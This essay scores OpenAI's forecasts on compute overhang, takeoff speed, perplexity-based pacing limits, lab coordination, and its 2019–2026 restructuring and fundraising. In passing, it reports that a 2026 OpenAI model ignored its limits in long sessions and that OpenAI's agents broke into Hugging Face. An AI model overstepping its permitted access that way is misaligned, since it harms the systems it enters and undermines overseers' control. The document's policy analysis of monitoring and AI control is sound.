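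The two cases give the critics some support. Tests for flattery, which OpenAI introduced after the GPT-4o update in 2025, would not have found the 2026 failures, in which a model ignored its limits during long sessions. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 post that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive". It also wrote then that the best time to act was before risks had fully materialized, but it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security only after its agents had broken into another company. Brockman described the need to think about safety as "new", according to Infobae, although in 2023 OpenAI had promised to operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. The critics correctly predicted a late reaction in this instance, though the harm was limited enough that OpenAI could still react.

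Altman no longer relies on the past having been mild either. On 18 November he told the conference that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, TheWrap reported. Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have improved.

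This brings back some of the caution before release that OpenAI had given up, since developers would have to show evidence of safety before moving on. It is compatible with iterative deployment if limited trials supply the evidence. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, and said it would publish its own progress on that measure. Outsiders could then check whether the company slows down when it reaches a threshold it set in advance, which the 2023 post never made possible.

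## The compute overhang argument for building AGI sooner

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race. Five years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman gave a safety reason for building AGI soon. He wrote that AGI could come early or late, and that progress after it could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was early AGI followed by slow progress.

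Altman argued that "shorter timelines", meaning an earlier AGI, seemed "more amenable to coordination" between developers. He also thought they were more likely to bring a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition from the first AGI to far more capable systems, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is existing computing hardware that a newly capable AI system could use at once.

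Altman kept some of the old worry. In the same essay, he wrote that developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced ones might have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to build new models. The combined plan was to reach AGI sooner but slow down near the end, which works only if other developers slow down too.

### How a delay can speed up takeoff

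Suppose, for illustration, that the world has enough suitable hardware today to run 1,000 copies of an AGI, and that the amount doubles every year. If AGI arrives today, people start with 1,000 copies and have a year before there can be 2,000. If it arrives in five years, there will be 32 times as much hardware, and its developers could run 32,000 copies almost immediately.

| Years from now | Copies if AGI arrives today | Copies if AGI arrives in year 5 |
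|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

Both worlds have 32,000 copies in year 5, but in the first one people have had five years to find out what goes wrong while there were fewer copies. The jump matters because the copies could do AI research, or the developer could use the extra hardware to train a stronger successor. If the amount of hardware doubles every d years, a delay of D years multiplies the hardware available when AGI arrives by 2^(D/d).

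### The best case for hurrying

Altman's version of the argument is one sentence long. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Hadshar and Lintz wrote a longer version they thought he might have in mind. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument, but they found it stronger than they had expected.

Proponents concede that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safest. Their case for hurrying is that the world may not be able to have both, because a long wait makes a sudden takeoff more likely. A new chip technology or a rush of investment could abruptly increase the supply of hardware. A ban on large training runs would also create an overhang, since data centres could keep growing while models stopped improving.

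They also thought coordination would be easier in 2023 than later. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them were Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Developing AI took so much hardware that everybody could see who was doing it. Over time, more companies might catch up, including Chinese ones, and their leaders might be less cautious.

Hurrying still shortens the time before AGI, so Hadshar and Lintz had to argue that time during takeoff is worth more. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation to check the next. Governments, which usually respond to things they can see, would have something to respond to. If Hadshar and Lintz are right, a leading company should use up spare hardware as it becomes available, even though this brings AGI closer.

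They felt least able to defend the claim that people could get through even a slow takeoff safely. They hoped that companies would slow down together once a test revealed a dangerous ability, and that AI systems could help with alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. They admitted their understanding of the technical arguments was shallow.

### The price of a pause

A commenter on the post roughly estimated the effect of a six-month pause in AI development, assuming that hardware and algorithms contribute equally to progress. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, but algorithms would not. When the pause ended, developers would make up about three months of progress almost at once. The pause would therefore add six months now and take away about three later.

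Let h be the share of progress that continues during a pause, and let v be the value of a month during takeoff divided by the value of a month now. A pause of T months gains T months now and loses h × T months of takeoff, which are worth h × T × v months now, so it is worthwhile only if v is less than 1/h. If h is one half, v must be less than 2. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the six-month pause is not worthwhile. If chip production also slowed down, so that h fell to 0.05, v would only have to be less than 20, and the same commenter should favour the pause.

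The formula also gives every lost month the same value as a month during takeoff. If a pause ends years before AGI arrives, developers will use up the spare hardware long before takeoff, so the months they skip will be ordinary months before it. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause just before AGI, which is when Altman thought developers might need to slow down.

Other commenters doubted that a company could choose a slow takeoff, because they thought the technology mostly determines the speed. One reply compared two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff is naturally fast and alignment is hard, so hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, so hurrying raises that chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% with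 waiting. Nearly all of that difference comes from the 50%, which is a guess. If it were 5% instead, hurrying would be slightly worse than waiting.

### Hardware, algorithms and money

The example with 32,000 copies assumes that hardware doubles every year whatever AI companies do. But companies that hurry towards AGI buy chips, and their orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. If they stopped hurrying and the supply grew by only 25% a year, it would be about 3 times as large after five years instead of 32. Another commenter on the post by Hadshar and Lintz thought chip factories would be easier to slow down than software, because making chips depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, where a few participants could hold up everyone else.

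Better algorithms can create an overhang too, because they let the same hardware do more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using publicly known recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. If algorithms improved at a similar rate in the earlier example, a late AGI would have about 1,000 times as much effective hardware, rather than 32 times.

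This helps Altman's case if algorithms keep improving during a delay, but hurts it if the improvement comes suddenly, because a discovery can make every existing chip more useful at once, and a company that hurried to buy chips will have more of them. Patel and Han's numbers come from small experiments, which may miss some of the gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones.

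An early AGI could also leave a funding overhang. If it arrives while developers are spending only a small part of what investors and governments would pay for it, they can multiply their hardware soon afterwards. Shorter timelines would then mean less hardware at first but faster hardware growth in the following months.

### The $7 trillion chip plan

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely contrasted this plan with Altman's essay from a year earlier, which had said he wanted to keep the overhang small. More chips would enlarge it. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the full amount, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on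 chipmaking equipment. Lovely wanted Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

People who debated the article offered several defences. One was that an overhang consists of idle chips, whereas Altman's chips would go straight into data centres, where developers would use them at once and learn from each step. They also argued that the chips would suit today's kinds of model and might not suit a very different one. But a developer doesn't need idle chips to exploit a new AGI. It can reassign chips from other work, such as answering ChatGPT users.

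Another defence started from a world in which nobody invested in AI for 20 years while computing kept getting cheaper. If the price halved every two and a half years, it would fall by a factor of 256, and $7 trillion worth of computing would cost about $27 billion. Someone would eventually spend that much, and AI capability would jump. This is a good reason to start developing AI early and proceed gradually, but it does not explain why Altman needed to increase the supply of chips.

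Lovely's critics were right that faster chip production need not increase the hardware available when AGI arrives. If AGI requires a certain amount of hardware, building chips faster only makes it arrive sooner. But the hardware supply then also grows faster during takeoff, the period Altman most wanted to lengthen. The chip plan therefore fits his preference for an early AGI but works against his preference for a slow takeoff. He could have argued that the supply would grow without him, but that is a different argument from the one in the essay.

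### Who is adding the hardware?

The essay implies several forecasts, and the scorer again has to supply the criteria and dates.

| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hurrying towards AGI uses up spare hardware without adding much to it | AI companies are not a main cause of the growth in AI hardware | November 2026 |
| Developers coordinate when the danger is near | The leading developers commit to a common limit that outsiders can check | End of 2027 |
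| Takeoff is slow | At least two years pass between the first AGI and systems far beyond people | After AGI |
| An early AGI leaves a smaller overhang than a late one would have | None (counterfactual claim) | None |

The first forecast is "contradicted". Lovely later put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of the reported $7 trillion, although the deals were to use computers and the $7 trillion was for chip factories. In September 2025 Altman visited an 800-acre site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI was developing with Oracle and SoftBank. According to Fortune (2025), he called it "just a small fraction of what we're building" and said that all of it together would still not meet the demand for ChatGPT.

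By August 2026 Altman was describing building computing capacity as one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that the work now includes chips, chip factories, electricity and financing. OpenAI had dropped products such as its video generator Sora to concentrate its scarce computing power and staff on general AI and infrastructure. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which have AI businesses of their own, together planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

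The stock of chips that a developer could redirect to an AGI has grown enormously, and AI companies caused much of that growth. A defender can point out that few chips sit idle because demand exceeds supply, but chips already in use could be redirected too. OpenAI might reply that its rivals would have built the data centres anyway. Nobody can test that reply, and making it means giving up the claim that hurrying keeps the overhang small.

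### Has takeoff already started?

Altman has used "takeoff" in more than one sense. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started", as AI News (2025) reported. In February 2026, in an interview at Express Adda, an event in New Delhi, he still described AGI as "pretty close", so by the usual definition takeoff could not have begun. In the same interview he said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* places that sentence at 38:45 in the recording. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) confirms that he spoke at Express Adda, alongside the India AI Impact Summit.

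Six months later, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* shows that he meant AI's effect on the economy. He had expected GPT-4 to disrupt software companies very quickly, but people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He thought this would make the transition "smoother and slower", and was grateful for it.

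The two remarks are compatible if models are improving faster than he expected while businesses adopt them more slowly. They make the essay harder to score, because they support a slow takeoff if it is measured by economic change and a fast one if it is measured by what the models can do. What the models can do matters more for the danger that worried Altman in 2023, since an AGI could improve itself in a laboratory without customers changing their habits.

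The best new evidence about the models is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). It reports OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before its developer trains it for particular kinds of work. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower value of either means better prediction.

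| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The losses come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The last column is e^(−loss), which assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the usual convention.

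In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The improvement from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

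Pretraining loss is a seriously incomplete measure of AI progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which the measure doesn't capture. A scorer relying on it would have seen little progress during some of the most eventful years in AI, so the sudden change in 2026 may exaggerate how much overall progress has accelerated. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph comes partly from how loss was measured; thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Early and later models also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the loss.

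### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A fast takeoff would most likely come from AI systems that improve their successors. In a comment on Pachocki's figures, Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that clever ideas lower the loss, and that models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Altman has said that OpenAI's internal models already speed up its research. After watching a model answer a series of long-standing mathematical questions, Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027".

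OpenAI's explanation of the 2026 acceleration gives less support to the idea that this loop is already driving progress. According to Free Press Journal, the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly credits automation, though it also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If OpenAI is right, the episode resembles what Lovely feared from more chips, which was that a company would buy far more compute and its models would improve faster.

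Outsiders can't check the explanation. Davidson argues that AI could cause an explosion of progress through software alone, and that algorithms that need large training runs would slow this only a little. He bases the second claim on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it. METR has studied the same question at Anthropic, but its public report has redactions. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi, suspects that the unredacted version contains Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's loss figures.

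The forecast of a slow takeoff is scored "undecided" because takeoff begins with AGI. However, Altman, who had recommended short timelines as the way to a slow takeoff, said in New Delhi that he now expects a faster one than he did before. By then, his company had spent years moving as quickly as it could. Perhaps he was wrong about the overhang, or perhaps the technology was always going to move this fast and a later start would have been worse.

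### Coordination in 2026

The 2023 essay also implied that developers would find it easier to cooperate if AGI came soon. Hadshar and Lintz's reasons for believing this are now weaker. Chinese developers publish models only months behind the best American ones, so the frontier is no longer a small group of Western companies. This supports their suspicion that coordination would get harder with time, but it also means that OpenAI hurried for three years without reaching AGI before the conditions for cooperation deteriorated.

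In 2026 the labs mostly made their decisions separately. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones, although he had earlier argued for 60 days. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes both companies' announcements, which came on the same day.

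In September, companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. Altman says they promised in it to establish safety standards for their systems, and he wants the discussion of perplexity to serve that aim. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies divide text into tokens in the same way, so outsiders can compare the two figures directly.

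Anthropic had not published its figures when thezvi wrote. He thinks the reason may be legal, since the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky. He also quotes its prospectus, according to which Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

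Pachocki has proposed that developers promise not to go below a certain pre-training loss until they can monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version, under which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. It is also easy to cheat. For example, a company could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have a higher loss on ordinary text than its abilities suggest.

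The 2023 essay's reasoning implies that such a limit would also create a compute overhang. Data centres would keep growing while models were held at the limit, and developers could take several steps at once when it rose. If hardware doubles every year, there would be about 8% more of it at the end of Anthropic's six-week postponement than at the start, and twice as much after a one-year limit. Short delays therefore add little overhang, even for someone who accepts the argument. A long delay would also need a limit on new hardware, or a rule that developers move up in small steps afterwards. Altman suggested something close to a hardware limit in 2023, when he said that developers might limit the growth of their compute.

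OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It also argues that without shared standards, cautious companies will be at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. This position is much closer to the concern about a race in OpenAI's Charter than to the claim that building AGI early makes cooperation easy. The verdict on coordination is "undecided" because developers have until the end of 2027 to commit to a common limit. As of early December 2026, they had exchanged data but made no binding commitments.

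### What only AGI can settle

The speed of takeoff can't be scored until people agree that AGI has arrived, and they may disagree about the date by years. Under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone who waits for proof of that in the economy will date AGI later than someone who relies on tests, and so will measure a shorter takeoff. The scorer should choose the starting event now, while nobody knows which choice will favour OpenAI.

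Altman also hedged in his 2023 essay, writing that even a transition that started slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". The essay is therefore consistent with both a slow takeoff throughout and a sudden jump at the end. A fast start, with the first AGI leading to far more capable systems within weeks or months, would contradict it.

Existing evidence can partly settle how valuable time before takeoff is compared with time during it. Researchers could list the most useful safety findings of the past few years and count how many required the strongest model available at the time. One that did was the finding that OpenAI's 2026 model ignored its limits in long sessions. If most of the findings could have been made with older models, extra years before AGI would be worth more than Hadshar and Lintz thought.

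Whether an early AGI left a smaller overhang than a late one is "untestable", and will remain so after AGI arrives. We will be able to measure how much hardware was available that day, but not how much would have been available if OpenAI had waited.

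## Restructuring OpenAI to raise capital, 2019 to 2026

Developing AGI quickly costs a lot of money long before there is an AGI to sell. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which can accept donations but has no shares to offer investors. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, and in October 2025 it gave that company ordinary shares. Both times it said its existing structure could not raise enough money. In December 2024 it had proposed a more drastic change that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

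| Date of claim | Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | AGI will cost billions of dollars | OpenAI raises more than $10 billion | End of 2026 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI can wait until after AGI to earn a return | It sells no products before then | Arrival of AGI |
| December 2024 | Large investors will stay away if the nonprofit keeps control | They refuse a large round on those terms | End of 2026 |
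| December 2024 | Large investors will stay away if OpenAI caps their profits | They refuse a large round on those terms | End of 2026 |
| October 2025 | The new structure will bring in capital | OpenAI raises more in the next year than in the year before | 28 October 2026 |
| October 2025 | The nonprofit will have major resources to give away | It pays out the $25 billion it has committed | End of 2035 |

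The scorer again chose the dates.

### The capped-profit company

When OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, it expected to "invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in computing, staff and supercomputers. It knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first, so it designed one and called it a "capped-profit" company.

A cap limits the total an investor can receive. An investor who puts in I dollars for a stake that grows to be worth W receives the smaller of W and m × I, where m is a multiple OpenAI agreed with that investor in advance. For the first investors m was 100, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before reaching the cap, and could see why some people thought the limit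 existed in name only.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. When the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote.

The forecast about cost is "borne out". In October 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Fortune (2019), which reported the remark, compared this with the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion a year. OpenAI (2024) wrote that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. United Way raises that much in little more than two years, so by OpenAI's own estimate Altman was probably exaggerating. He turned out to be right because the estimate was far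 too low. In March 2026 alone OpenAI raised $122 billion, about 26 years of United Way's income, and it still did not claim to have AGI. OpenAI gave the $10 billion figure five years after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a number published at the time.

Nobody can test whether donors would have given enough. OpenAI received $137 million in cash donations and at least $100 million in computing credits, a small fraction of even the $10 billion estimate. But it stopped depending on donors in 2019, before GPT-3 and ChatGPT made it famous, so nobody knows how much a later appeal would have raised, though few informed people would expect it to have reached $100 billion.

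OpenAI was wrong about when it would need to earn money, a subject it said less about. In 2019 it wrote that its structure gave it flexibility about how to create a return, and that "we hope to figure that out only once we've created safe AGI". By 2020, according to its own later account, it had to show investors that its technology could earn money before AGI, so it built its first product, the API. That forecast is scored "contradicted", after only fifteen months. The need for capital changed OpenAI's daily work well before it changed the legal structure again.

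### Two claims inside the December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it again had to raise more than it had imagined. It said investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI planned to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, or PBC. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies register, a PBC's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit that the company names. A conventional company has no such named benefit.

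The plan combined two separate changes. First, uncapped ordinary shares would replace the capped stakes. Second, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science.

The investors' demand for conventional equity explains the first change but has little to do with the second, the change of control, because a company can issue ordinary shares while a nonprofit appoints its directors. OpenAI gave a different reason for the change of control, saying that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The plan as a whole therefore needed both the weak claim that investors would not pay while their profits were capped and the strong claim that they would not pay while the nonprofit was in charge.

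The record at the time was mixed. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that October under the old structure, in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. Fortune also wrote that some investors may have declined to invest because of the structure and the caps. The News International reported that Anthropic, already a PBC, had just received another $4 billion from Amazon. That was less than OpenAI had raised with its caps in place.

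### How much money depended on restructuring

By spring 2025, OpenAI had signed deals that would make failing to restructure expensive. Investors in the October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, attached a much larger condition to the deal it signed on 31 March 2025, which was worth up to $40 billion.

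Press accounts of SoftBank's condition give sums ranging from $20 billion to $30 billion, but they are consistent because the figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $40 billion | The whole deal, including money from co-investors |
| $30 billion | The second instalment, including co-investors |
| $22.5 billion | SoftBank's own part of the second instalment |
| $20 billion | The reported cut to the whole deal if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 |
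| $26.6 billion | That cut plus the $6.6 billion from October 2024 |

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the first figure and says that SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the deal to co-investors and invest the other $30 billion itself. The second instalment was also $30 billion, by coincidence. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of its own share in April 2025, according to TechInformed, which left $22.5 billion to pay. Verdict, citing The Information, reported that SoftBank's board approved the $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete a restructuring that would allow it to list on a stock exchange.

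OpenAI had not yet received most of the $26.6 billion that some accounts said it might have to give back, since SoftBank had paid only the first instalment. If OpenAI had failed to restructure, SoftBank's deal would have shrunk to $20 billion. Even then, SoftBank and its partners were prepared to put three times as much into the old structure as OpenAI had raised in its record round six months before.

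This bears on the weak claim because "need" suggests that investors would provide nothing without conventional equity, whereas SoftBank's contract made only about half of its $40 billion conditional on it. That was a powerful reason to restructure, but in the December 2024 post OpenAI did not explain that the choice would affect how much it could raise rather than whether it could raise anything.

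### What changed on 28 October 2025

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. At the time, it was negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The restructuring took effect on 28 October. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in his announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, that the company had made several changes because of those negotiations.

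| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board controls the company | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new PBC and can replace them at any time |
| Profits | Caps on investors' returns, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No caps; every shareholder gains in proportion |
| The nonprofit's stake | A claim on everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
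| Microsoft | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the shares |
| Employees and other investors | Capped stakes | 47% of the shares |

OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive shares later, will give it significant additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The value of the 26% stake implies a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company, which matches the valuation in an employee share sale that SiliconANGLE (2025) described.

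Microsoft also accepted looser terms. According to Fintool, OpenAI can run products other than its API on any company's cloud and develop some products with third parties, and Microsoft can pursue AGI without OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors, "Already, we have roughly 10x our investment". Since 27% of $500 billion is $135 billion, this implies that Microsoft invested about $13.5 billion.

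The new control is weaker than the old in one respect. The old company's operating agreement obliged it to put the charitable mission above everything else, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion. The PBC's directors must instead balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and they have no fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) to put it first. The Foundation can dismiss directors who neglect the mission, but almost all of its own directors also sit on the PBC's board, an overlap that OpenAI says is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". At the start, the only Foundation director not on the PBC's board was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised a second such director within a year.

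Even so, the critics got more than OpenAI had offered in December 2024. In its November 2025 update, Not For Private Gain described that proposal as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. The Foundation now governs safety through Kolter's committee, and both attorneys general have said they will monitor whether OpenAI keeps to its mission.

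### The money came anyway

| Structure | Date | Money raised | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 2015–2019 | $137 million in cash | Donations |
| Capped-profit company | 2019 | Over $100 million | Returns capped at 100 times the investment |
| Capped-profit company | From July 2019 | About $13.5 billion from Microsoft | Capped returns; limits on using other clouds |
| Capped-profit company | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Investors could reportedly reclaim it if OpenAI did not convert |
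| Capped-profit company | April 2025 | About $10 billion, of which $7.5 billion from SoftBank | First instalment, paid before the restructuring |
| PBC | December 2025 | About $31 billion, of which $22.5 billion from SoftBank | Second instalment, paid after the restructuring |
| PBC | March 2026 | $122 billion | Conventional shares; SoftBank pays in three instalments |
| PBC | November 2026 | $11–15 billion (unconfirmed) | Conventional shares |

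The rounds in the table add up to about $30 billion for the capped-profit company over six years and about $165 billion for the PBC in just over one year. The table leaves out some smaller rounds. The April and December 2025 instalments belong to a single deal, which closed at $41 billion because the co-investors put in $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion.

SoftBank completed the deal on 26 December 2025, two months after the restructuring. It then committed another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions" according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that it has been paying in instalments of $10 billion and borrowed the July payment under a bridge loan. Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion to the same round, which totalled $110 billion when OpenAI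 announced it in February and $122 billion when it closed on 31 March.

The strong claim is "contradicted" because the Foundation appoints every director, and OpenAI still closed a round more than eighteen times the size of its October 2024 round. This is a fairly good test because OpenAI didn't choose the circumstances freely. It had wanted the PBC to control itself but kept the nonprofit in charge after negotiating with the attorneys general, so investors had to decide whether to invest on terms that OpenAI had not preferred. SoftBank's reported condition fits this result, since it concerned a future stock-market listing and OpenAI could satisfy it without removing the nonprofit.

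A defender of the December 2024 plan could answer that investors accepted the nonprofit's control only because the restructuring had weakened it. That is possible, but it would mean the nonprofit's control is worth less to the public than OpenAI says. OpenAI can't easily make this argument while also claiming that the nonprofit is firmly in charge.

The weak claim is "untestable" because OpenAI never offered investors a large round with permanent profit caps, so nobody could refuse one. Investors in the October 2024 and April 2025 rounds put in money while the caps were in place, but they expected OpenAI to remove them and had negotiated protection in case it didn't. The best evidence is the financial penalty SoftBank negotiated in case OpenAI failed to restructure. It suggests that permanent caps would have cost OpenAI a lot of money without cutting it off from investment.

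### The 2026 rounds and the delayed listing

OpenAI's forecast that the new structure would bring in capital is scored "borne out". OpenAI received about $10 billion in the year before 28 October 2025 and secured about $153 billion in the year after, though some of that arrives in instalments. It is less certain that OpenAI can keep raising money at this rate.

In November 2026 OpenAI had to settle for less capital than it wanted. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a target of at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and had received $11 billion by 6 November. CNBC later put the round at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.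 The two sums could describe different stages of the same round. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the round, so the scorer should treat both sums as reported figures. The $1.25 trillion valuation would still be about 47% above OpenAI's March valuation.

OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public, although a public sale was a large part of the case for ordinary shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June and later postponed it, citing growing public concern about the risks of AI. Some experts think the company also worried about what the market would pay for a business with such losses. Anthropic listed its shares in November despite the same public concern, which suggests that concern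 alone doesn't explain the delay. However, the concern may have affected OpenAI more, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding shares paid to staff. That loss is about 78% of the $14 billion that internal documents had once projected for the whole year. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Subtracting both amounts from March's $122 billion leaves $37 billion for 2028, which is consistent with a Financial Times report that the money could run out that year.

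OpenAI's claim that it needs "more capital than we'd imagined" keeps coming true. By 2026, however, the claim partly describes OpenAI's own spending plans, since the company decides how much hardware to buy.

### Terms that OpenAI had agreed to

In October 2024 OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly reclaim it unless the company restructured. In December it told the public that investors needed a simpler structure. The following March it signed the SoftBank deal, which put another $20 billion at risk if it did not restructure. By then investors clearly did need a simpler structure, but partly because OpenAI had agreed to these terms.

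OpenAI could reply that the terms came from worried investors seeking protection, and that a company short of money can't choose its investors' concerns. On this view, the contracts are evidence for the stated reason, since they show that professional investors insisted on conventional equity and backed the demand with a penalty.

Alternatively, the investors may have asked for protection because OpenAI had told them it planned to restructure. In that case, the clauses don't prove that they would have refused to invest without a restructuring. Outsiders would need to know who first proposed the conversion, and at what price investors would have gone without it. The contracts contain only part of the answer, which is the smaller sum SoftBank would have invested if OpenAI didn't convert.

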